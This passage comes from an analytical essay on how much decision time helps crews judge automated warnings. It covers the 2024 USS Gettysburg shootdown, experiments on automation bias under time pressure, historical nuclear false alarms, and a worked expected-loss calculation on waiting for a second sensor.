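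Part of the reason was automation bias. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that sailors throughout the chain of command relied too much on the ship's technology and missed warning signs. They trusted Link 16 and IFF, which had both been breaking down for weeks. Evidence of these failures existed on board but had not reached the people who needed it.

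Another reason was lack of practice together. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The cruiser took no part in planning the raid, and the group had not circulated the air-defence plan to every unit. When commanders reassigned some of the bombing aircraft to defend the ships, Hodges called his superiors to say he was surprised. An officer in the group told investigators that they had rushed through a list in their joint training, with no chance to repeat anything that went badly.

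Even the first mistaken launch did not prompt an effective review. A military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer then supervising operations, gave no order to cease fire. By the published timeline, the two launches came within about a minute of each other, so a faster order would have protected the second fighter only if it had come almost at once. The investigators believed this was possible and found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stepped in to stop the second shot.

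#### How the second fighter escaped

As far as the published accounts show, nobody on the ships saved the second aircraft. Its crew saw the first fighter explode, then another missile rise from the cruiser and turn towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners to outrun it. When it kept following, he thought they would have to eject, but he told his weapons officer to "give it one more second" and kept his hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet, before falling into the sea. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) puts the miss distance at about 100 feet.

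The crew of the first fighter had also watched their missile before acting. At first they assumed it was aimed at a drone, but when it turned towards them they concluded that they couldn't avoid it. The pilot heard it explode just after his parachute opened. Waiting one more second could have killed both men. The second crew had a little more warning because they had seen what happened to the first, and they had a reason to stay because their missile's rocket motor was burning out. Even so, the investigators said the second crew would also have been justified in ejecting.

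#### What waiting would have cost

If Hodges had held his fire, both fighters would have landed on the carrier. The crew might soon have had better evidence, since the helicopter had landed and the cruiser's radar was returning to full coverage. They could also have identified the F/A-18s by calling the carrier to ask which aircraft were still in the air. According to The Washington Times (2025), "multiple data points" should have shown that the fighters were friendly.

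But the danger was real, as Houthi cruise missiles had been flying towards these ships that night. In the earlier case, two missiles badly damaged the *Stark*, which did not fire at them. Hodges's crew had been told for weeks to expect the kind of attack they thought they saw. A captain who always waited for a voice check before firing would probably lose a ship eventually. The investigators' narrower criticism is that Hodges had time to check on this occasion, and that his own group already had the information that should have made him hesitate.

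They did not place all the blame on him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in the region, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the group, and that a better assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude". Sources disagree on what happened to Hodges. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him in January 2025, while The Washington Times notes that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the report does not mention a dismissal for cause. The Navy has declined to publish any punishments.

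Navy engineers later found that the IFF fault affected other surface ships too, and the Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting the combat system's software. Those repairs should make crews' screens more accurate, but extra seconds or minutes to decide will still do little good if nobody in the room uses them to tell the captain he may be wrong.

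## Experiments on time pressure and trust in automated advice

Psychologists can test the effect of decision time by giving people a task, an automated adviser that is sometimes wrong, and more or less time. These experiments are small versions of the problem in the *Gettysburg* shootdown, which nobody can rerun with an extra minute to see what would have changed.

In most of these experiments, a participant makes a first judgment alone, sees the machine's answer, and then gives a final judgment. Switching from a correct answer to the machine's wrong one counts as automation bias. Rejecting correct advice is often called algorithm aversion. If the machine is reporting an attack, automation bias means accepting a false alarm and algorithm aversion means missing a real attack.

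People who are short of time often rely more on automated advice. The evidence that more time helps them catch its mistakes is much weaker.

### Less time to look

Two recent experiments directly varied the time people had to decide. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested members of the public, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested medical professionals. An older experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, used a similar design. In the table, d is the size of a difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

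| Study | Participants and task | Time allowed | Errors by the aid | Reliance on the aid under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 129 online participants decide whether two photos show the same person | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to look | 7.7% of answers | Changed their answer in 17.7% of trials at 2 seconds, 14.8% at 10 seconds (d = 0.23) |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology professionals estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images | 10-second countdown, or no limit | Large errors on about half the images | Weight given to the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1 (d roughly 0.5) |
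| *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* | About 45 people search images of luggage for a target | 5 or 10 seconds | 15% of answers | No increase found |

Hua and colleagues told their participants truthfully how accurate the face-recognition system was. The less time people had to look, the worse their first answers were and the more the system helped them. Final accuracy was nearly the same in all three conditions, between 77.6% and 79.8%. Hurried people switched answers more often, but that doesn't necessarily mean they trusted the system more. Their first answers were wrong more often, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more chances to switch.

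When the system was wrong, seeing its answer made people less accurate. Their accuracy fell by a relative 44% with two seconds to look and 31% with ten, but the difference between these drops was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors in each time condition, too few to establish whether the time limit mattered. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, gave results in the same direction that were also not significant.

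The pathologists estimated each image twice, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's prediction. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often bad advice pushed an estimate from the correct side of a clinical threshold to the wrong one. This happened in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. These estimates missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but that comparison rests on only 38 cases, and the researchers did not test it for significance. On average, the AI still made the pathologists' estimates more accurate.

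In the luggage experiment, time affected accuracy more than the aid did. Accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five. Most of the loss came from people overlooking something dangerous. These misses rose by 9.4 percentage points, while false alarms rose by 4. The aid slightly lowered accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%.

Earlier studies also disagree. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues treated time as a resource that people need to move away from a machine's suggestion, and tested this in two experiments with online workers who predicted students' performance with an AI's help. According to Rosbach and colleagues' summary, people with less time stayed closer to the AI's prediction. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which participants with more time were more likely to abandon their first answer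 for the AI's.

These results can both be true, because people who have time to reconsider may move towards the machine's advice or away from it. Whether the extra time helps depends on how often the machine is right and on whether people can learn anything new while they think.

### Extra time without extra evidence

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people deferred to a robot's random advice even when they had as long as they wanted to answer. In a simulated drone mission, 135 participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say from memory which it had contained. A humanoid robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

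When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. If they had reversed equally often whether they were right or wrong, it would have fallen to about 46%, so they kept some ability to tell good advice from bad. Those who kept their original answer had been more confident in it at the start.

The participants could not use the extra time to check anything, because the mark was gone and the robot was their only other source. Hua and colleagues also removed the faces before showing the system's answer. The American officers of June 1980, by contrast, could look at sensor data and telephone NORAD. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend their task to model military targeting procedures, and we can infer little from it about an operator who can consult a second sensor.

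In another military-style task, reported in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants gathered evidence step by step to find a hostile ship. Those who took more steps were more accurate (a correlation of 0.47), but this compares different people, so those who searched longest may have been more careful or better at the task. An automated aid cut the average search from 20 steps to about 16 and also raised accuracy.

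Longer deliberation can also make people reject good advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on AI-supported diagnosis, longer decision times were associated with lower odds of accepting correct advice (an odds ratio of 0.58, where 1 would mean no difference), but also with higher odds of rightly sticking to one's own answer when the AI was wrong (3.09). That benefit appears to have been limited to the low-stakes group, since the published estimates for participants with higher stakes combine to an odds ratio of about 1.

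The researchers did not assign these decision times, so people may have taken longer because a case was difficult or because they already doubted the AI. Still, the results give reason not to judge a delay only by the false alarms it catches.

### Forced pauses and first judgments

A designer could require people to think before they see the advice, using what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, some had to commit to an answer first, and others saw the advice only if they asked for it.

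The measures were all meant to interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen. Together they reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, benefited most. However, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the same measures also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right.

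*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar exchange in three preregistered experiments, whose plans were published in advance. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs of faces, half with the AI's answer on screen from the start and half with the answer available on request. They asked for it in about a quarter of the trials where they had the choice.

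Overall accuracy was no better when people had to ask for the AI's advice. When the AI was right, their odds of a correct answer were about 13% lower, which was only just significant. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better, but not significantly. Those who did ask were more inclined to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Showing the advice only after people had made a first judgment that conflicted with it did not improve overall accuracy either.

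Forced reflection has also failed outright. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, reports a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three measures to force reflection did not reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with little need for cognition. This is a serious limitation for warning crews, whose members cannot be chosen only for how much they enjoy hard thinking.

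The effort needed to check automated advice may matter more than a pause before acting on it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice only when checking the AI was easier than doing the task alone. SAC's new rule after June 1980 fits this finding, because a duty officer could compare his two displays in seconds. A 30-second wait alone would only have given him more time to look at the same numbers.

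Requiring a first judgment also takes time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure answered significantly faster when they saw the AI's recommendation at the start, and were about as accurate as those who saw it after giving a first answer. Time pressure also slightly increased overreliance on advice that came after the first answer. If an operator has only seconds, requiring an answer before showing the advice could do more harm than good.

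### Cadets and the general public

Few experiments have used military participants. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age who had also attended university.

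Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They did this ten times, with seven or ten seconds for each decision. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI, which they could follow or ignore. The advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than in the face-matching studies.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost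 no difference for the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets also did much better in untimed practice, getting 77% correct against the public's 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. The statistical adjustment may not have fully removed the effects of that difference.

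The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The totals roughly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which people had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

Kahn and colleagues did not analyse the seven-second and ten-second rounds separately, so their experiment supports the idea that trained people can resist bad advice under time pressure but does not show whether three more seconds would have helped.

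They also cite a real case in which people wrongly overruled a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### From volunteers to trained crews

Online workers lack a missile crew's training, and nothing terrible happens if they are wrong. Professionals do somewhat better, as might be expected. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more years of experience relied less on the AI.

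Experience offers only limited protection, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions from a supposed AI were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Patriot crews in 2003 had also learned to trust a system that was usually right.

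Another difference is that several of the nuclear alerts came in the early hours of the morning, when an officer's feeling of certainty may be unreliable. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 experiment on detecting undersea threats, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. The automatic cues did not improve detection when people were alert.

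The largest obstacle to applying these results to missile warning is the difference in base rates. Anyone who had accepted every answer from Hua and colleagues' system would have scored 92.3%, while people using their own judgment scored 79%. Doubting the system usually made things worse. By contrast, every mass attack that missile-warning systems reported in 1979 and 1980 was false.

The time limits also differ. Two to ten seconds resembles the last moments of a Patriot engagement, but is much shorter than the six minutes of November 1979. These experiments mostly tested people one at a time, whereas an officer in a command post can ask someone else what is on their screen. Kahn and colleagues recommend laboratory studies of teams, which would come closer to those conditions.

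## When waiting is worth its cost: the cases compared and a calculation

The experiments and the incidents in the table suggest that extra time helps people mainly when they can use it to learn something new. All times in the table are measured from the first warning. In the American missile alarms, decision time was roughly 20 minutes for ICBMs and between zero and four minutes for missiles from a submarine close to shore.

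| Case | Decision time | First doubt | Resolution | Contradicting evidence | Were the early steps reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | 0 to 4 or about 20 minutes | 1 minute | Under 6 minutes | Working satellites and radars showed no launches | Yes: fighters and a command aircraft took off |
| SAC and the Pentagon, 3 June 1980 | 0 to 4 or about 20 minutes | Within 3 minutes | About 15 minutes | No sensor data; displays disagreed | Yes: crews started engines; a command aircraft took off |
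| SAC and the Pentagon, 6 June 1980 | 0 to 4 or about 20 minutes | About 2 minutes | 4 minutes | The same | Yes: crews started engines |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | 8 to 15 minutes in most accounts | Under 5 minutes | About 15 minutes, when radars could see | Only five missiles; operators saw no launch | No steps known |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | About 10 minutes | Unknown | 8 to 12 minutes | The rocket was heading out to sea | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
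| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | None before firing | After the shootdown | The aircraft's changing flight path | No: the battery fired |
| Patriot and the first F/A-18, 2003 | Seconds | None before firing | After the shootdown | The target's speed, on a tab nobody had time to open | Readying the launchers seemed reversible, but the battery fired |
| Patriot and the second F/A-18, 2003 | Longer, but not recorded | Before firing | Before firing | Flight data | Yes: the crew held fire |
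| USS *Stark*, 1987 (a real attack) | 6 minutes to the first launch, 8 to impact | 6 minutes | 8 minutes, when the missiles hit | The aircraft turned towards the ship at 4 minutes | Yes, but the crew hardly took any |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | 10 seconds, according to Iran | None before firing | After the shootdown | The military had approved the flight | No: the operator fired |
| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Not published | After the first launch | After both launches | Friendly symbols on the tracks | No: the ship fired |

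In the 1979 and 1980 false alarms, doubts about the warnings began within about three minutes. That would have left plenty of time if the missiles had been ICBMs, but almost none if they had come from submarines near the coast.

When crews fired on friendly aircraft, there was evidence that contradicted the alarm, but they usually couldn't see it. A few more seconds would probably have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, because their computer was about to reclassify the aircraft. The same delay would have done little for the Iranian operator, who had no working line to the people who knew about the airliner.

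### The loss from acting and the loss from not acting

Suppose an officer believes that an attack is real with probability p. Call the loss from acting on a false alarm C_F, and the loss from failing to act on a real attack C_M. If he acts, his expected loss is (1 − p) × C_F. If he doesn't, it is p × C_M. Acting is the better choice when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a miss and a false alarm would be equally bad, the person deciding should act once an attack is more likely than not. If a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, a probability of 10% is enough.

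C_M is easy to overestimate because it covers only the damage that acting would have prevented. Launching on a correct warning saves the missiles that would otherwise have been destroyed in their silos, and perhaps the president's ability to give the order, but it does not stop the incoming warheads. C_F is the damage from a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. It is hard to argue that C_M exceeds C_F while submarines can still retaliate, so the threshold for launching should be at least one half and probably much higher.

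Deterrence, which supporters of launch on warning would say this leaves out, depends on what the enemy believes beforehand. By the time the president sees a warning, either deterrence has failed or the alarm is false, and launching cannot change which of these is true.

Starting a bomber's engines is at the other extreme. Doing so on a false alarm wastes fuel, wears the engines and deprives crews of some sleep, while missing a real attack could mean losing the whole bomber force. If the miss is 100,000 times as bad (an invented figure), crews should start engines whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about one in 100,000. The same warning can therefore justify starting the engines without coming close to justifying a launch.

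A 2011 instruction for the US command responsible for nuclear forces follows this logic, though it may since have been replaced (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*). For short-range missiles in a war zone, the instruction accepts more false reports in return for speed. For an attack on North America, it leaves "little room for error". According to the instruction, operators can adjust the balance between detection and false reports but can never eliminate false reports.

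The rule requires a rough estimate of C_M. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, which applies a related test to warnings of war, concludes that such a test can minimise risk if the detection system indicates an upper limit on the deaths to come. The threshold should therefore be different for a display showing five missiles than for one showing 1,400.

### How often a possible threat is a real one

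The probability p depends heavily on the base rate. Marsh (1985), a US Navy lieutenant, took the yearly numbers of conferences in her thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, from a letter the Air Force had sent her. Hart and Goldwater had already published the same figures for 1979.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
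|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over seven years, officers evaluated 999 possible threats, and none was an attack. The yearly number rose almost sixfold, which Marsh attributed to new and more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the criteria for convening a conference. She also wrote that in all six threat assessment conferences the sensor site had no sign of a launch. That cannot be right for at least two, because in October 1979 the Mount Hebo radar itself generated the report, and in March 1980 the missiles were real.

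The calculation below starts from the 78 possible threats of 1979. It leaves out the 1,544 routine conferences because officers did not consider those events threatening. Everything else in it is invented for illustration:

- The Soviet Union really attacks once a century.
- The attack shows up first as one of the possible threats.
- A second, independent sensor confirms 99% of real attacks.
- The second sensor also wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000.

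At the 1979 rate there would be 7,800 possible threats in a century, and one would be real. The probability that a given threat is an attack, before anyone checks it, is therefore about one in 7,800.

The second sensor would confirm about eight of the 7,799 false alarms and would almost certainly confirm the real attack. If both sensors report an attack, the probability of an attack is 0.99 / (0.99 + 7.8), or about 11%. If the second sensor shows nothing, the probability drops to about one in 780,000.

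| What the officer knows | Probability of a real attack | Start bomber engines? (threshold 1 in 100,000) | Launch missiles? (threshold 1 in 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports a possible threat | 1 in 7,800 | Yes | No |
| The second sensor agrees | 11% | Yes | No |
| The second sensor shows nothing | 1 in 780,000 | No | No |

SAC's old instruction to alert the crews at any indication of attack fits the first row, and its new instruction to compare the displays first fits the last row.

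Even when two sensors agree, launching would be right only if missing a real attack were nearly eight times as bad as starting an accidental nuclear war. A third independent source as good as the second would raise the probability of a real attack from 11% to 99%. A nuclear explosion on American soil could be that source, and a president who rides out an attack is in effect waiting for that evidence.

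The figure of one in 780,000 applies only if the second sensor was working and could have detected an attack. The Soviet radars could not have detected one when Petrov made his decision in 1983.

#### What happens if the assumptions change

The rate of one attack a century is a guess, and the record can do little to improve it, because seven years without an attack are compatible with one a decade or one a millennium. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper from a Stanford research centre, points out that there may be too little evidence to give more than fuzzy probabilities, and asks how decision-makers should allow for this when the stakes are so high.

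In the example, if one attack were expected every 1,000 years, agreement between the sensors would mean about a 1% probability of a real attack. If one were expected every ten years, as might be the case in a severe crisis, the probability would be 56%. Officers could therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same displays on a quiet day and in a crisis.

Officers could also give strategic intelligence too much weight. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair as writing that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about Soviet intentions, and that positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. In the example, a second sensor that agrees multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, while a crisis that makes attacks ten times as frequent multiplies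 them by about ten. Officers who treat the two as equal can mistake a crisis plus one faulty sensor for a confirmed attack.

The sensors might also make the same errors. If the second sensor wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the 11% would fall to about 1%.

A second sensor does not help when the warning comes from a real but harmless rocket. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that officers quickly dismissed most Soviet test launches because of the direction of their tracks, but that a few lasted long enough for SAC to take precautions. If half of the 78 possible threats had been real rockets, the probability of an attack would still be about one in 4,000 after both sensors agreed. When the rocket is real, officers have to wait for the track, as they did in March 1980.

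### The price of a few more minutes

Waiting for a check is a third option besides acting and doing nothing. For an officer who would otherwise act at once, it pays when

(1 − p) × (share of false alarms the check would catch) × C_F > p × (loss from the delay).

The left side is the loss from mistaken actions that the check would prevent. The right side is the probability of an attack times the expected harm from responding late, including the chance that the check wrongly clears a real attack. An officer who would not act on the current evidence loses nothing by waiting, provided he can still act after the check is done.

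The Patriot shootdowns are closer to the balance point than the nuclear alarms. Suppose a missile symbol has an even chance of being a friendly aircraft, shooting down an aircraft kills two people, and letting a missile through kills 28, as the Scud did at Dhahran. Firing then leads to fewer expected deaths whenever the chance of a missile is above 2 / (2 + 28), or about 7%, so a crew forced to choose immediately should fire.

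If ten more seconds would expose 80% of the false symbols, waiting would save 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8 lives per alarm. If the delay let an extra 5% of real missiles through, it would lose 0.5 × 0.05 × 28 = 0.7 lives, and waiting would be slightly better. If it let an extra 10% through, it would lose 1.4, and firing would be clearly better. No crew could know that percentage to within a few points.

The result changes if the missile threatens only the battery, as the supposed anti-radiation missile did. With five people at risk instead of 28, the expected loss from waiting is 0.25 lives even if 10% of real missiles get through, so the crew should wait. If the possible aircraft is an airliner with 176 people aboard, waiting is much better.

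For missile warning, Marsh estimated that the second sensor, a radar, would confirm the satellite's report 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch, depending on the missile's trajectory. She allowed three minutes for sending and carrying out a launch order, and some time for the conferences.

| Attack | Assumed flight time | President's time if radar confirms at 5.5 minutes | President's time if radar confirms at 9.5 minutes |
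|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM | 30 minutes | 20.5 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Submarine-launched missile | 12 minutes | 2.5 minutes | None |

Marsh thought six minutes was more realistic for the launch order because crews would have to overcome shock and disbelief. That would cut three minutes from each of the president's decision times for an ICBM attack and leave almost no time for a submarine attack.

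Waiting for the second sensor therefore takes a modest part of the time available in an ICBM attack and most or all of it in a submarine attack. Even when submarines are close, waiting deprives the president only of the option to launch on a single report, which he should not use because such a report in the example has a one in 7,800 chance of being real. Waiting does put the bombers and command aircraft at a disadvantage, but their crews can prepare while the officers check.

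Marsh also noticed that a slow conference can be "a blessing in disguise". If impact is predicted in ten minutes and the officers are still arguing after fifteen, there was probably no launch. The Pentagon's duty officer used this reasoning in October 1979, after the false report from Mount Hebo.

Waiting for more reports is worthwhile only if the reports have different causes. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who must either warn a leader now or wait to learn more, and it allows for correlated signals. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile in 2003 are an example of such correlation.

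Visible precautions can also set off the exchange of alerts that reporters asked Pentagon officials about in 1980. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* points out that the other side's response would seem to confirm the original alarm. Officers judging whether an alarm is real should therefore give less weight to enemy activity that begins after their own precautions.

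### Alarms that outlast the time available

In the calculation so far, the check always finishes in time. Several researchers have modelled what happens if it doesn't.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the sequence from warning to launch during a major crisis. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to distinguish a false alarm from an attack unless they adopted launch on warning, and found evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced to adopt it. Under that posture, NORAD's false alarm data implied about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

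Barrett and colleagues use part of the same approach, and their version shows where such a high figure might come from. They assume that the time needed to resolve an alarm varies randomly around an average y. The probability that the alarm is still unresolved when the decision time w runs out is then e^(−w/y). The *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of y. For the United States under launch on warning, it gives a most likely decision time of about 20 minutes for an ICBM attack and 3.25 minutes for a submarine attack.

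With these values, an apparent ICBM attack would outlast the decision time about once in 330 alarms, and an apparent submarine attack about 40% of the time. At the 1979 rate, a 30-day crisis would include about six possible threats. If one or two of them were apparent submarine attacks, the odds would be similar to those of Wallace and colleagues.

Even if an alarm went unresolved, leaders would still have to decide to launch because of it. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for assuming they would launch automatically. That model also treated every missile display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. Marsh counted only those that led to a threat assessment conference, which gave six false alarms in seven years rather than 999. She complained that such models left out the actual decision process, in which people could stop the sequence at several points.

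Marsh's own estimate has the opposite weakness. She averaged the six false alarms of 1978 to 1980 over six years, which gave one a year. She therefore argued that under launch on warning, an accidental war could come in as little as a year if the president chose to launch on a single unconfirmed sensor report.

For two sensors that have to agree, Marsh made much the same calculation as the one that gives a coincidence every 26,000 years, but counted only overlaps of at least three minutes, long enough to carry out a launch order. For ICBMs, she allowed up to 27 minutes between the two errors, and such overlaps should happen no more than once in about 19,500 years. For submarine missiles, she allowed up to nine minutes, and they should happen no more than once in about 58,400 years.

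These very long intervals again depend on the sensors' errors being independent. Marsh acknowledged that sabotage or the spread of nuclear weapons would shorten the intervals. The one-year figure is no better as a forecast, because none of the six alarms reached the president.

#### A range instead of a single number

Barrett and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches. They drew a diagram of the events that would have to coincide for one country to launch by mistake, gave each a range of possible values, and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values from those ranges. The preprint of their paper gives a median probability of 0.9% a year for an inadvertent US–Russian nuclear war, though it carries a warning that the published version differs significantly. Nine-tenths of the results lie between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median falls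 to 0.3%.

The least certain input is how likely a leader is to launch after being told of an apparent attack. No leader has ever done so. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues count one comparable event, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and use a statistical formula that gives an average launch probability of one in three. For a crisis they have no cases, so they treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two.

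If Podvig is right that the 1995 alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, this method loses its only comparable event, and the estimated chance of a launch in calm times rises from one in three to one in two. The estimate rises, oddly, because the method counts a near miss as evidence of restraint. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar effect in another part of their model, where fewer false alarms raise the estimated chance that any one of them will reach a leader.

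They also checked their results against history, but the check is weak because 37 years without an accidental war rule out only an average probability above 8% a year, with 95% confidence. They advise readers to focus more on the ranges and trends than on particular values.

Comparisons within the model are more useful than its totals, because some of the doubtful inputs affect both sides of a comparison. If one country credibly kept its missile submarines far enough from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long as ICBMs to arrive, the median modelled risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.5% a year. If both did, it would fall to 0.3%, so longer decision time would remove about two-thirds of the modelled risk without more accurate sensors. But this result relies on the assumed pattern of resolution times, which Barrett and colleagues admit they chose more by mathematical reasoning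 than from data.

### We know only the alarms that ended well

Every false missile warning that historians have been able to study ended without nuclear war. A severe enough war might have destroyed the records and perhaps killed the historians, so the nuclear cases are weak evidence of how often waiting fails.

A larger sample does not solve this. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, sets out 14 ways such a war could begin and collects 60 historical incidents. Using that many incidents guards against relying on a few famous stories, but people survived every false alarm on such a list.

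The selection also biases the table of cases in the other direction, making officers look slower than they usually were. The famous alarms are the ones that lasted longest or had the most dramatic effects, while most of the 999 possible threats ended at the lowest level of conference and left no story. Stories about air defence also favour waiting, because a crew that fires promptly at a real missile attracts little attention. Patriot crews did so nine times in Iraq, and waiting might have lost some of those interceptions.

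The records of 1979 and 1980 show what information reached the officers and when, and this part of the evidence does not depend on how the alarms ended. Working sensors that showed no missiles would have contradicted the displays whatever anyone did next.

The larger gap concerns real attacks. No American or Soviet officer has watched a nuclear attack begin on a screen, so nobody knows how often a cautious crew would fail to recognise one. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that Americans have become too confident that a war would build up slowly, and that operators should train for a real surprise. The worked example assumes that the second sensor misses 1% of real attacks, which may be far too low if the people reading it have learned from hundreds of false alarms to expect another. A miss rate of 10% would barely change the 11%, but the chance of a real attack when the second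 sensor shows nothing would be about ten times higher.

### A machine could have checked faster

On 3 June 1980, a computer could have compared NORAD's message with the direct sensor data in a fraction of a second, without anyone making a telephone call or starting the engines of a hundred bombers. SAC's later rule was simple enough to program, so the objection is right for this kind of error.

NORAD did automate much of the checking afterwards. Hart and Goldwater's list of repairs includes a cyclic redundancy check, a protection against transmission errors that the messages had lacked. Such checks run continuously and are not subject to fatigue.

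But an automatic check catches only the errors its designers thought of. NORAD's first software repair did not catch the same fault when it recurred three days later, and Patriot's computer could not detect that the Tornado's transponder had failed.

Designers also have to decide in advance what a missing signal means. If a computer cancels every alarm that the radars don't confirm, an attacker who disables the radars can cancel the warning. Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, says NORAD worried about this enough to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. A computer following that rule would issue a warning if a power cut disabled a sensor during a crisis. An officer can telephone the radar station to ask what happened, though he may not get an answer.

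The objection is therefore a good argument for letting machines do the comparison, but not for having them decide sooner. Most of the waiting in the nuclear alarms was for evidence to arrive, and faster computers would not have shortened it.

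## How decision time is protected, lost or gained today

Governments can change how much decision time they have without changing their computer systems. A country gains time if it is prepared to absorb an attack before responding. It loses time if the missiles aimed at it are faster or if damaged sensors delay the first warning.

### Launch postures in 2026

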